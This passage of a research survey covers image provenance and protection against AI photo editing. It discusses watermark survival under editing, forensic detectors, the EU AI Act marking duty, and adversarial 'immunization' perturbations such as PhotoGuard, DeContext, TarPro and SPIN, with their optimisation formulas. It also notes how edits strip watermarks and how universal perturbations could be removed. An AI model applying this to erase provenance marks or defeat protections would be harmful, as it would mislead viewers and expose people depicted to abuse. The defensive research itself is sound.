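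Editing adds a further problem because fingerprints are meant to find near duplicates. A search for the edited blue-coat picture could easily return the camera's signed manifest for the red-coat original, and a hasty viewer might take it as proof that the blue coat is authentic. C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a substitute for an exact byte match, presumably to avoid this mistake. If the software shows the two pictures side by side, however, the same search makes the edit easy to see.

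### How an editor erases a watermark without trying

A watermark hidden in a photograph's pixels should survive a screenshot, and the better ones do, but instruction-driven editing is much harder on them. Compression damages the pixels that carry the watermark, whereas an editing model replaces them with newly generated ones. The model is trained to reproduce things like coats and faces, not the faint pattern spread over them, even if it detects one.

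In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added artificial patterns to pictures and ran them through several editors. The patterns ranged from broad, gradual variations in brightness to very fine texture. The broad patterns mostly survived, while the medium and fine ones largely vanished, much as they do when a picture is blurred. Many watermarks are placed in fine texture because people don't notice them there.

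The same researchers built W-Bench, a benchmark that tested eleven existing watermarks, plus two versions of their own method, VINE, against the editors of the time. They set each detector so that it would wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a thousand. These are some of the percentages of watermarked pictures that the detectors still recognised after editing:

| Watermark | InstructPix2Pix | UltraEdit, no mask | UltraEdit, with mask |
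|---|---|---|---|
| MBRS | 83.5 | 7.5 | 99.6 |
| StegaStamp | 93.7 | 51.2 | 98.8 |
| TrustMark | 77.7 | 43.5 | 76.6 |
| RivaGAN | 6.2 | 4.1 | 34.3 |
| VINE-Robust | 97.5 | 86.9 | 99.96 |

The two UltraEdit columns are the most informative because they use the same model. With a mask, the user marks the region to change and the editor is meant to leave the rest alone. Without one, the editor can alter the whole picture, and detection of MBRS falls from nearly every picture to about one in thirteen. Lu and colleagues also note that MBRS and StegaStamp gain their robustness by visibly degrading the picture. Their own method, VINE-Robust, appears to perform best, but the 86.9% is a fairer measure of it than the 97.5%, because the higher figure comes from InstructPix2Pix, an editor they had used to train it.

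These results are from 2024, and newer editors seem to damage watermarks more. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used FLUX.1 Kontext, a large model that follows free-form instructions, to edit pictures carrying one of three watermarks. Detection rates after editing ranged from 16% to 75%, even though the test allowed ten times as many false alarms as W-Bench did. The rate for VINE on pictures of bedrooms was 23.9%.

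VINE hides a 100-bit message in each picture. An unmarked picture should match about 50 of those bits by chance, and if the bits behave like coin tosses, roughly one unmarked picture in a hundred will match 62 or more. After the edits, the decoder got an average of 60 bits right on the bedroom pictures, so it could not distinguish most of them from unmarked pictures that matched unusually well by chance.

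Whether a watermark survives depends heavily on the editing model. Another of the three watermarks, SleeperMark, survived in 99.9% of church pictures edited with an older model called DiffusionCLIP but in only 33.9% of those edited with FLUX.1 Kontext. Developers therefore can't promise that a watermark withstands "editing" in general. A better detector doesn't solve the problem either. Wu's team retrained the decoder on up to 3,200 edited pictures and still couldn't recover the lost watermarks, which suggests that editing had removed the information rather than made it hard to read.

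Wu and colleagues retrained the editor instead. They rewarded it for staying close to its usual edit while keeping the hidden message readable, and changed its behaviour only in the last six of 28 steps, which settle fine detail. Detection rose to between 97.8% and 100%, with almost no change to what the pictures showed. So current editors can be trained to preserve watermarks, but the operator has to want this and needs the watermark's decoder for the training. Someone running the ordinary FLUX.1 Kontext at home will keep erasing watermarks without knowing it.

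Editing a picture may remove a watermark added by a photographer or by another AI editor. Suppose a hosted system makes a deceptive picture and watermarks it properly. If a user then asks an editor running on their own computer to warm the colours slightly, the result may be nearly the same picture with no readable watermark.

### What a watermark on the finished picture shows

An editing system can also add its own watermark to its output. Google's SynthID, which exposed the fake delivery-company badge, works this way, and *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes its use on images at internet scale. If a detector finds SynthID in the blue-coat picture, the viewer learns that a system using SynthID produced at least some of the pixels. That was enough to show the badge was fake, because no real company badge should come out of an image model.

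The watermark is much less informative for the photograph of the woman at the bus stop. It would be there whether the user had changed her coat, removed it or only brightened the sky, and it would also be there if the model had invented her from a text prompt. Locating the watermark within the picture wouldn't help much either. The editing model produced every pixel, so the mark can cover her largely accurate face as well as her inaccurate coat.

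If the uploader cut out the new coat and pasted it onto the original photograph, as Ilyosbekov did with jaws and noses, only the coat would carry the mark, so the mark's location would be more informative. But a small patch has little room for a watermark. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) tested five methods for marking individual objects in a picture, using 55 kinds of alteration, and found that the methods performed poorly on small regions. Inpainting elsewhere in the picture could also damage the mark, because it changed pixels outside the selected area.

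Watermarking the original photograph can reveal where someone has altered it, because the edit damages the watermark there. *EditGuard* (2023) uses this method, and in its own tests it still located inpainted areas after JPEG compression and added noise. But the method relies on the editor leaving the rest of the picture alone. An editor that redraws everything would probably damage the watermark everywhere, so the resulting map would show that the picture had been edited but not where. EditGuard also embeds a separate copyright message, which in W-Bench's tests was readable after fewer than one in a thousand InstructPix2Pix edits. Lu and colleagues fairly point out that EditGuard's designers had trained it only for mild damage.

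A missing watermark is even weaker evidence of a picture's origin than a present one. The picture may be an untouched photograph, it may come from an editor that adds no watermark, or a later edit may have removed the mark. Detectors can also report a watermark where there is none. When Kazempourradi's team ran TrustMark's built-in detectors on unmarked images, they flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% as marked, depending on the version. The team recommends checking for the exact message that the software expects to find, which is sensible but requires knowing that message in advance.

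### Detectors and small edits

A picture with neither a manifest nor a watermark can still be checked with a forensic detector, a model trained to recognise the statistical traces of AI. Small edits should be harder to detect than fully generated pictures because they leave fewer traces. An experiment by Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, who restored the original pixels around an inpainted object, suggests a problem that is harder to deal with.

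The researchers tested both people and automatic detectors on these pictures. Detectors that did well on ordinary inpaintings did far worse once the original pixels around the edit were restored, often little better than guessing. They had mostly been detecting the slight loss of fine detail that the encoder and decoder cause across the whole picture.

A detector of this kind measures how a picture was processed, which is a poor guide to whether the picture misleads anyone. It may well flag a family portrait that a generative editor has only brightened, and it may clear a photograph into which someone has carefully pasted an invented object. In text-to-image generation, by contrast, evidence that a model processed the whole picture is also evidence that the model invented it.

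Training detectors on pasted edits should help somewhat. But nobody should treat a clean result from today's detectors as evidence that a photograph is unaltered, especially when someone's job or reputation depends on one small detail.

### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, so it now covers established editing tools too. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026).

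The duty has exceptions for law enforcement, for AI that assists with standard editing, and for AI that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, interpret these terms. They aren't binding, but regulators are likely to start from them. A picture that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic, so being mostly real doesn't exempt a photograph from the duty.

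For the exceptions, the European Commission (2026) asks whether the edit affects the content's meaning, style or intent. Its examples include these:

| No marking duty | Marking duty |
|---|---|
| Minor cropping, lightening or sharpening | Extreme changes of light or colour that alter the message |
| Removing red-eye or dust spots | Replacing a face or substantially modifying it |
| Blurring faces, deleting or obscuring a background | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects so that the meaning changes |
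| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Altering a person's skin colour or body shape |

This line is sensible because it depends on what the picture shows, not on how many pixels changed. A generative editor that only brightens a photograph doesn't have to mark the result, even though it has redrawn the whole image. But somebody has to judge whether an edit changes the meaning. The blue coat could pass as a minor colour adjustment in a holiday album, but it would change the meaning a great deal if the police were looking for a woman in a red coat.

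The Commission changed which edits must be marked while it was drafting the text. Covington (2026), another law firm, reported that the May draft required marking when AI added colour to a black-and-white picture, but the final text exempts this edit. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison from August, lists adding colour and blurring faces both as needing a mark and as exempt. If specialist lawyers have trouble keeping track, a small photo restoration company surely will too.

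Altering someone's skin colour is on the Commission's list of changes that need a mark, and the editing models that Seo and colleagues tested often lightened skin when the user hadn't requested it. A provider that decides whether to mark an image from the instruction alone could therefore leave out a required mark. Marking every output avoids this and is much simpler to build, but it gives red-eye removal the same mark as a fabricated scene.

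The marking duty also doesn't require providers to keep a full provenance chain, the European Commission explains, so a mark can comply with the law without identifying the original. Viewers learn that AI was used on the picture but not what it looked like before, which is the information that matters most for an edited photograph.

A separate rule, Article 50(4), requires visible labels on deep fakes. It applies to deployers, so it doesn't cover people who use an editor privately, and a hidden mark from the provider doesn't satisfy it. Removing a passer-by from the background doesn't necessarily make a photograph a deep fake, but heavily editing the background of a news picture might. A label doesn't affect whether a picture, such as a nudified photograph, is legal.

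### The June 2026 Code of Practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drafted the code, which has one section for providers and another for deployers. Around 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to Paul Weiss.

Signatories must mark images with two layers, digitally signed metadata that states whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and an invisible watermark. Using both makes sense because metadata can hold a detailed history but is easily lost, while a watermark is harder to lose but holds very little. The IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, argues that C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the description of the metadata layer.

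Signatories must also offer a way to check pictures for their marks, normally for free. At present a fact-checker has to try one company's tool after another, and C2PA's list of recognised soft bindings alone included 44 kinds of watermark in September. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. The Code leaves forensic detection optional because the available tools don't yet meet the law's quality standards, and the experiment with restored pixels supports that judgement.

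Under one commitment, when someone uploads a picture to edit, signatories will keep any metadata marks it already carries, as far as is technically feasible. This would preserve the camera's manifest in the bus-stop example. But the wording that the IPTC quotes covers only "existing metadata markings", not watermarks in the uploaded pixels, which are the marks editors most often destroy by accident. Wu's experiments suggest that an operator could preserve some watermarks too, so a later version of the Code could reasonably include this. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years.

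The Code encourages signatories to list the original and the edits in the metadata but does not require it. Leaving this optional probably made the Code easier to sign, but it also means that a signatory can comply fully and still tell the viewer of an edited photograph little more than that AI was used.

### One label for retouching and fabrication

In 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata showed signs of AI tools. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs that they had only retouched, and objected that they were being accused of inventing the scene. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July. In September, for pictures that had only been edited with AI, it moved the label into a menu.

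The photographers were right that the label misled people, but Meta's solution sorts pictures by whether a model edited or generated them, and gives the edited ones the less visible label. Some of the most harmful fakes, such as a nudified photograph or a picture that places an employee at a demonstration, are edited photographs, so they get the same label as a photograph with dust removed.

The European Commission has tried to be more precise by offering deployers three icons alongside the Code. Paul Weiss describes one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one with further details behind it. Separating generated from modified content answers the complaint that labels make a retouched photograph look like a fabrication, but it doesn't distinguish a retouched photograph from a falsified one. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina,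 2026) lists the boundary between deepfakes and ordinary editing among the questions that regulators will have to settle case by case.

A label such as "Coat colour changed with AI; original available" would be more useful to a viewer of the bus-stop picture than any icon. An editing system could write it automatically from the instruction, and an honest user would have no reason to object. But the label would be accurate only if the model made the requested change and no others, and in this case it would omit the change to the jaw.

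### Recordings as a check on testimony

Labels and manifests matter partly because people use photographs to settle disagreements. The philosopher Regina Rini argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings support our trust in what other people tell us. A recording can correct a false story, as when a photograph shows that a man was in a room he denied being in. People who know that a camera may have caught an event are also more careful to describe it honestly, even if nobody checks the recording.

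Rini fears that convincing fakes will weaken both effects. A recording would then be like any other testimony, only as reliable as the person who vouches for it. The argument was about deepfakes in general, but edited photographs show the difficulty especially well. The blue-coat picture is still good evidence that the woman was at the bus stop, since only her coat was changed. But a viewer who knows only that something has changed can't safely rely on any of the picture.

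Photographs arguably never had this authority on their own. Courts, for example, have long wanted a witness to confirm that a picture is accurate. That weakens the contrast between a trustworthy past and an untrustworthy future, but the worry remains, because a liar has less to fear from a photograph if everyone assumes that anyone could have changed it in seconds.

Whether people have lost that much trust is an empirical question. The viewers Kramer and colleagues tested trusted fakes, whereas Rini worries about people rejecting real pictures. But both mistakes can become more common together, since someone may believe a fake that suits them and reject a real picture that doesn't.

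The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit liars get from such doubt the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd meeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake. Thousands of people had been there, and other pictures and videos quickly disproved the claim. A false claim that a photograph was edited is harder to disprove than a false claim that it was generated, because the speaker can concede nearly everything in the picture. A politician photographed at a dinner can agree that the dinner took place and that the restaurant and the suit are right, but insist that somebody added the man in the next chair. Witnesses to the dinner can refute that only if they remember who was sitting there.

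A signed original from the camera would be a strong answer to such a claim. Most photographs don't have one, and a missing manifest isn't evidence of forgery. If audiences treated it as evidence, they would doubt people with old phones and witnesses who stripped their metadata so that a government couldn't trace them.

A person shown in an abusive edit needs the original photograph to prove that the edited picture is false. Julie Yukari could point to the photograph she had posted, in which she was wearing a red dress. But someone photographed by a colleague at an office party may never have seen the original, and the only copy may be on the phone of the person who made the fake.

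## How protective perturbations disturb an editor

A protective perturbation is a change to a photograph's pixels that is too faint for people to notice but enough to make an AI editor fail. The person posting the photograph makes this change beforehand, whereas refusals, watermarks and Content Credentials depend on whoever runs the editor. Researchers also call this protection immunization. If the woman at the bus stop had protected her photograph and the protection worked, a stranger who uploaded it with a cruel instruction would get back a smeared picture or a clean picture of somebody else.

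The technique comes from researchers' discovery, more than a decade ago, that a change too small to see can make a neural network misclassify almost any picture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey how people now use this security flaw to protect pictures. They point out that the owner has to act first. The owner can alter a photograph only before it goes online, while the person who misuses it can choose the software afterwards and process the file as they like.

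### The optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the photograph, $c$ the instruction and $f(x,c)$ the edited picture. The owner adds a perturbation $\delta$, a small positive or negative number for every pixel value, and posts $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. Most methods start from this problem:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x+\delta,\,c),\; f(x,\,c)\big).$$

$D$ measures how much two pictures differ, for example by the average squared difference between their pixels. The goal is therefore to find the perturbation that makes the edit of the protected photograph differ as much as possible from the edit of the original. $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, and $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change.

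An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each number move up or down by at most 8. A pixel in the red coat with the values (180, 30, 40) could become anything from (172, 22, 32) to (188, 38, 48). The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so all 786,432 values in a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels can change.

Many small changes can add up to a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Suppose, as a much simplified case, that the editor's response were the sum of the photograph's 786,432 values, each multiplied by 1 or −1. Randomly raising or lowering each value by 8 steps would typically shift the sum by about 7,000, because most of the changes would cancel out. Raising by 8 steps every value that is multiplied by 1, and lowering the others by 8, would shift the sum by about 6.3 million, and the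 photograph would look no more altered.

The owner can't solve the problem exactly as written, because they don't know what instruction a stranger will type or which editor the stranger will use. Computing $\delta$ also usually requires the editor's weights, which are public for open-weight models but not for commercial ones. Nasery and colleagues found that existing methods failed on commercial editors. Much of the later research looks for ways to cope with these unknowns.

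### PhotoGuard's two attacks

*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard, the starting point for most later methods. The paper calls PhotoGuard's two versions attacks because the photo's owner is in effect attacking the stranger's editing software.

The encoder attack disturbs only the first stage of editing, in which the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the photograph into a latent:

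$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $z_{\text{target}}$ is the latent of a useless picture, such as a plain grey rectangle. A person still sees a woman at a bus stop in the protected photograph, but its latent is close to the grey rectangle's, and the rest of the model has only the latent to work from.

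PhotoGuard finds $\delta$ by projected gradient descent, which almost all the later methods use too:

1. Run the current version of the photograph through the encoder and measure how far its latent is from the target.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel value whether raising it slightly would bring the latent closer to the target or take it further away.
3. Move every value by one small, fixed step in the direction that brings the latent closer.
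4. If a value has now moved by more than $\varepsilon$, set it back to the limit. This is the projection. Then repeat from the first step.

In symbols, with step size $a$ and the squared distance above as the loss $L$, each round computes

$$\delta_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta_k - a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big).$$

Salman and colleagues used 200 rounds, with a step of 2/255 and a limit of 16/255 on how far each pixel value could move from the original. A value that always moved in the same direction would reach that limit after eight rounds. The remaining rounds are useful because the best direction for one pixel changes as the others change.

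The encoder attack has a weakness, which is that the model still follows the text. When Salman and colleagues asked for a picture of two men watching tennis to become a wedding photograph, the protected version still produced two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. Their second version, the diffusion attack, therefore aims at the finished picture:

$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}}\rVert_2^2.$$

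With this attack, the wedding suits disappeared. But computing the gradient means tracing the effect of each pixel back through every denoising step, which needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte data-centre graphics card had, so Salman and colleagues traced it through only a few steps. Even so, when Gu and colleagues timed the diffusion attack on a newer card, it took 311 seconds per picture, compared with 8.4 seconds for the encoder attack.

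To test protection, Salman and colleagues made 60 edits of protected photographs and compared them with the same edits of the originals. One of their measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}},$$

where RMSE is the typical difference per pixel value, in brightness steps. A lower PSNR means a larger difference. It averaged 14.9 decibels for the encoder attack and 13.6 for the diffusion attack, or very roughly 46 and 53 steps. Random noise of the same strength scored 19.2, which is still about 28 steps, although Salman and colleagues describe those edits as almost identical to the unprotected ones. So a sizeable difference in pixels doesn't mean that an edit has failed.

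PhotoGuard's tests gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a description of the finished picture and, for the wedding edit, a mask that kept the men's heads unchanged. Salman and colleagues warned that no perturbation is guaranteed to work on later models. They proposed a policy under which developers would offer a tool for protecting photographs and train each new model to fail on the perturbations already in circulation. A hosted service willing to do this could more simply refuse any picture with an opt-out mark. The idea makes more sense for open-weight models, because a weakness trained into the weights is harder to remove than a filter.

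### Protecting against an unknown instruction

EditShield was the first method designed for editors that take instructions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *EditShield*, reasoned that since the owner can't foresee the instruction, the perturbation shouldn't depend on it. Like PhotoGuard's encoder attack, EditShield changes the photograph's latent, but it has no target picture and simply pushes the latent as far as possible from where it was:

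$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\lVert \mathcal{E}(T(x+\delta)) - \mathcal{E}(x)\rVert^2\big] - \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2.$$

The last term penalises visible changes. The transformation $T$ is a random blur, a rotation by 5 degrees or a crop, and averaging over these makes the perturbation more likely to keep working after someone has altered the file.

Chen and colleagues protected 3,000 pictures with a perturbation budget of only 4/255, then edited them with InstructPix2Pix and an improved version of it. In one example, the instruction was to turn a picture of a girl into a cartoon, but the editor replaced her with a group of cartoon characters. Protection worked better against adding or replacing objects than against changing the background or style. Rewording an instruction, such as from "make it on fire" to "make it burn", made little difference, which is expected because the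 encoder never receives the instruction.

Other methods disturb later stages. *DCT-Shield* (2025) sorts previous methods by whether they alter the latent, the model's noise predictions or both. It lists AdvDM and Mist as altering both. Researchers first built these two methods to stop models from copying artists' work.

Another group of methods disturbs attention, the mechanism that links words to parts of the picture. In many diffusion editors, each word of the instruction has an attention map, with high values where the model connects the word to the image. For "change the red coat to blue", the map for "coat" should have its highest values over the coat. A 2024 method called Semantic Attack alters the photograph to lower these values in the region where the edit belongs.

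Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits*, found that Semantic Attack often identified only part of that region because it used a fixed cut-off, treating every point with a value above 0.02 as relevant. For the word "sunset" in one picture, this picked out only a small piece of the sky. Their method rescales each map and chooses a new cut-off each time. It then lowers attention inside the region and raises it elsewhere, so that the editor tends to change the wrong part of the picture. It also makes the model's noise predictions as wrong as possible.

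Attention maps depend on the instruction, so a perturbation computed with one instruction might not work against another. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Semantic Attack's success rate on the editor Stable Diffusion 3 fell from 68% to 58% when the instruction changed. But EditShield's rate also fell, from 60% to 50%, even though it doesn't use the instruction, so the new instructions may have been easier for the editor to carry out.

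### DeContext and diffusion transformers

Newer open editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext are diffusion transformers. They divide the uploaded photograph and the unfinished output into small pieces called tokens, join them with the tokens of the instruction in one sequence, and let every token draw on every other through attention. Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first tried the standard approach on FLUX.1 Kontext, choosing $\delta$ to make its predictions as wrong as possible. The outputs were slightly blurred and oddly lit, but the face was still clear.

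They then switched off the attention from the output to the photograph inside the model, and the result followed the text alone and no longer showed the person. An owner can't reach into a stranger's copy of the model, so DeContext looks for pixel changes with the same effect. It measures the share of attention that the output gives to the photograph,

$$r = \text{average over output tokens } i \text{ of } \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{photograph}} A_{ij},$$

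where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and the attention from each token adds up to 1. If a piece of the output draws 30% of its attention from the photograph and the rest from the text and other pieces of the output, it contributes 0.3. DeContext adjusts the pixels to push $r$ towards zero.

Shen and colleagues found that the photograph had most of its influence in the noisiest steps, at the very start of denoising, and in about 25 of the network's layers, so the method works only on those to save computing time. In each round, it picks a random instruction from a list of 60, including "Add glasses to this person". One photograph takes 800 rounds, which they ran on an 80-gigabyte data-centre card that few people have at home.

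Unlike PhotoGuard, DeContext aims to make the editor produce a picture that looks good but shows someone else. If someone submitted a photograph of the woman at the bus stop with a nudification request, the editor would ideally produce a nude picture of a person nobody would mistake for her.

The perturbation is stronger than most. Shen and colleagues give their budget as 0.1. That is about 25 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 13 if they run from −1 to 1, which is also common. When they halved the budget, the faces in the output stayed noticeably closer to the originals.

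They also describe a failure that is more worrying, because many abusers want to place someone in a false scene. When an instruction asked for a completely different scene, with the person climbing a snowy mountain with a backpack, the protection changed little beyond the person's size. They explain that the model relied mostly on the text and gave the photograph little attention, so the protection had little to suppress.

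### TarPro: blocking only harmful edits

The methods above are meant to ruin every edit, including harmless ones. Someone who protects a family portrait may still want a cousin to be able to brighten it. *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to block harmful edits and allow the others.

They start from the observation that a harmful instruction often consists of a harmless one with something added. An instruction to undress a woman and put a hat on her contains the harmless request for a hat. Let $c_h$ be the whole instruction, $c_b$ its harmless part and $M$ a measure of difference. TarPro minimises the sum of two terms within the budget:

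$$M\big(f(x+\delta, c_h),\, f(x, c_b)\big) + M\big(f(x+\delta, c_b),\, f(x, c_b)\big).$$

The first term is small when the harmful instruction produces only the hat, and the second is small when a harmless instruction works as it would on the original photograph. In training, TarPro weights the second term a tenth as much as the first. It uses a separate neural network to produce the perturbation from the photograph, instead of the usual pixel-by-pixel search.

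TarPro's perturbations were also fainter than those of the methods Shen and colleagues compared it with. Its protected pictures scored more than 40 decibels against the originals, a typical change of under 3 steps, whereas EditShield's scored 27. But the comparison may not have been fair, because EditShield seems to have exceeded the stated budget of 8/255. A change of at most 8 steps can't score below about 30 decibels.

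The larger difficulty is that Shen and colleagues trained TarPro only against nudity, violence and gore. Putting the woman in a swimsuit, removing her hijab or placing her at a demonstration involves none of these, so TarPro would probably treat such an edit as harmless and help it come out well. A method that blocks every edit does not have this gap. TarPro suits people who mainly fear nudification and want their pictures to stay editable.

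### Other editors and other photographs

A photo's owner has to compute the perturbation on a particular editor, but a stranger may use a different one. A perturbation is said to transfer if it also disturbs models it was not computed for, though the effect on them is usually much weaker. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents TDAE, an addition to existing methods that is meant to improve transfer.

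TDAE's first part looks for perturbations whose effect is robust. If each possible perturbation is a point on a map, and the height there is how badly the edit fails, then another editor has a similar map with the hills slightly shifted. A perturbation on a narrow peak may then be halfway down a slope, while one on a broad plateau stays high. TDAE therefore subtracts a penalty for steepness, $\lambda\lVert\nabla_\delta D\rVert_2$, from the difference $D$ that it maximises.

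The second part addresses differences in how editors represent the same words. Periodically, TDAE keeps the photograph fixed and adjusts the numbers that represent the instruction until the edit starts to work again. It then changes the photograph so that the edit fails with these new numbers too.

The gains were consistent but small. The test used 100 pictures, 35 of them portraits. When the researchers computed Semantic Attack's perturbations on InstructPix2Pix and tried them on Stable Diffusion 3, PSNR averaged 20.98 decibels without TDAE and 19.64 with it, or roughly 23 and 27 brightness steps. On InstructPix2Pix, Semantic Attack with TDAE reached 15.32 decibels, or about 44 steps. The two editors may react differently to any disturbance, but a large part of the protection seems to have been lost when the perturbations were transferred to Stable Diffusion 3. These figures measure only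 how different the outputs looked.

Universal perturbations address a different practical problem, the need to run a long computation for every photograph. Gu and colleagues trace the idea to research from 2017, which found single patterns that misled image classifiers on many pictures. For editing, one would choose a single $\delta$ that works well on average over $n$ training photographs:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(x_i+\delta,c_i),\,f(x_i,c_i)\big).$$

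A phone could then protect a new picture instantly by adding the stored pattern to it. But the pattern isn't tailored to any one photograph, so it should protect less well than a tailored one with the same budget. It is also easier to remove. Anyone who has one photograph both with and without the pattern can subtract one version from the other to recover $\delta$, then remove it from everyone else's pictures. Averaging a few thousand protected photographs of the same size would probably expose it too, because the scenes would blur together and the shared pattern would remain. A network that produces a different perturbation for each photograph, as TarPro's is meant to, could be nearly as fast without this weakness.

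### SPIN's shortcut to the finished edit

In October 2026, Gu and colleagues published SPIN, a method designed to get the benefit of PhotoGuard's diffusion attack with much less computation. The diffusion attack is slow because it runs the whole edit. Attacks on an earlier stage are faster, but the later denoising steps can undo some of the damage. SPIN runs only the start of the edit and then estimates the end in a single step.

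The estimate rearranges the formula that adds noise in training, in which $\alpha_t$ falls as the noise grows. A prediction $\hat\epsilon$ of the noise in the current latent $z_t$ then gives a prediction of the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

Early in the process this guess is rough, but the early steps largely determine the picture's layout, so a perturbation that spoils the guess tends to spoil the edit too.

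SPIN first edits the unprotected photograph once, all the way through, and keeps the resulting latent $z_{\text{ref}}$. In every round of the search, it runs the first step or so on the protected photograph, adds four different samples of random noise to get four slightly different continuations, and estimates where each would end. It then changes the pixels to increase the average distance from the reference:

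$$J(\delta) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big(1-\cos\big(\hat z_0^{(k)},\, z_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big).$$

The four continuations make the perturbation less dependent on one particular run, though most of the effect came from the one-step estimate. On Stable Diffusion 3, the distance between the finished latents was 0.06 with random noise, 0.28 with a single continuation and 0.31 with four. Eight continuations took much longer and brought no consistent improvement. With four, SPIN took 16 seconds per picture, twice as long as PhotoGuard's encoder attack and about a twentieth as long as its diffusion attack.

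Gu and colleagues tested each protected picture with the instruction used to compute the perturbation and with five others, which are a more realistic test because an owner can't know what a stranger will type. With those five, SPIN's success rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 3, but only six points higher on InstructPix2Pix.

### What counts as protection

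DeContext, TarPro and SPIN each report a clear success, but they measure different things:

| Method | Editors | Pictures | Budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeContext | FLUX.1 Kontext | Faces of 50 people from the CelebA-HQ collection | 0.1 | ArcFace similarity between the input and the output, for "a photo of this person" | 0.79 without protection, 0.12 with it |
| TarPro | InstructPix2Pix, MagicBrush, HQ-Edit | AI-generated portraits | 8/255 | Share of harmful instructions that gave nudity, gore or violence | 49%, 51% and 47% without protection; 10%, 9% and 11% with it |
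| SPIN | Stable Diffusion 3, InstructPix2Pix | 500 photographs, artworks and other pictures | 8/255 | Share of edits with new instructions that failed or were unusable | 85% and 91% with protection |

All three are more informative than the measure most earlier work relied on, which is how different the edit of the protected photograph looks from the edit of the original. That measure follows directly from the optimisation problem but has little to do with what the person in the photograph needs.

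*Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the instruction "make her a witch". The editor gave the woman heavy witch make-up when her photo was unprotected. When the photo was protected with PhotoGuard or Semantic Attack, the editor gave her other features, such as a pointed hat. These pictures looked quite different from the unprotected edit, so the protection scored well, but they all still showed her as a witch. An editor can usually follow an instruction in many ways, and a perturbation that only switches it from one to another does not protect the person in the photo.

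In TarPro's tests on InstructPix2Pix, EditShield changed the outputs more than any other method, but software judged 49.35% of them harmful, compared with 49.34% without protection. On HQ-Edit, the harmful share rose from 47% to 85% with PhotoGuard's protection. The software may have misjudged badly distorted pictures, so the rise could be partly an error. But the results give no reason to think that a strange-looking output is harmless.

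Dong and colleagues propose a better measure, the immunization success rate, which is used in SPIN's row. It counts an edit as blocked if the output doesn't follow the instruction or is too poor to use. In SPIN's tests, two AI models evaluated every output separately, and an edit counted as blocked only if both classified it that way. The new measure can reverse the old ranking. On Stable Diffusion 3, AdvDM and Mist changed the outputs by almost the same amount on a standard scale of visual difference (0.54 and 0.53), but AdvDM blocked 84% of edits and Mist 56%.

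The success rate also has a flaw, because it counts edits that would have failed without any protection. Gu and colleagues don't report how often unprotected edits failed in their tests. On InstructPix2Pix, an old model that makes many mistakes, every earlier method scored at least 79% with the new instructions, which suggests that this failure rate may have been high. If the editor would have failed 60% of the time anyway, SPIN's 91% would mean that it stopped about 31 of every 40 edits that would otherwise have worked. That would still be a good result, but a less impressive one. Three of SPIN's authors also helped to devise the measure, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

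For a photograph of a person, "too poor to use" is also a doubtful criterion. The standard attack that Shen, Cui and Yang tried on FLUX.1 Kontext made the output much worse in quality by one common measure, but the face still had a similarity of 0.68 to the original on CelebA-HQ. Although a judge might well call such a picture unusable, someone could use it to humiliate a colleague, because a blurry nude with her face on it is still recognisably of her.

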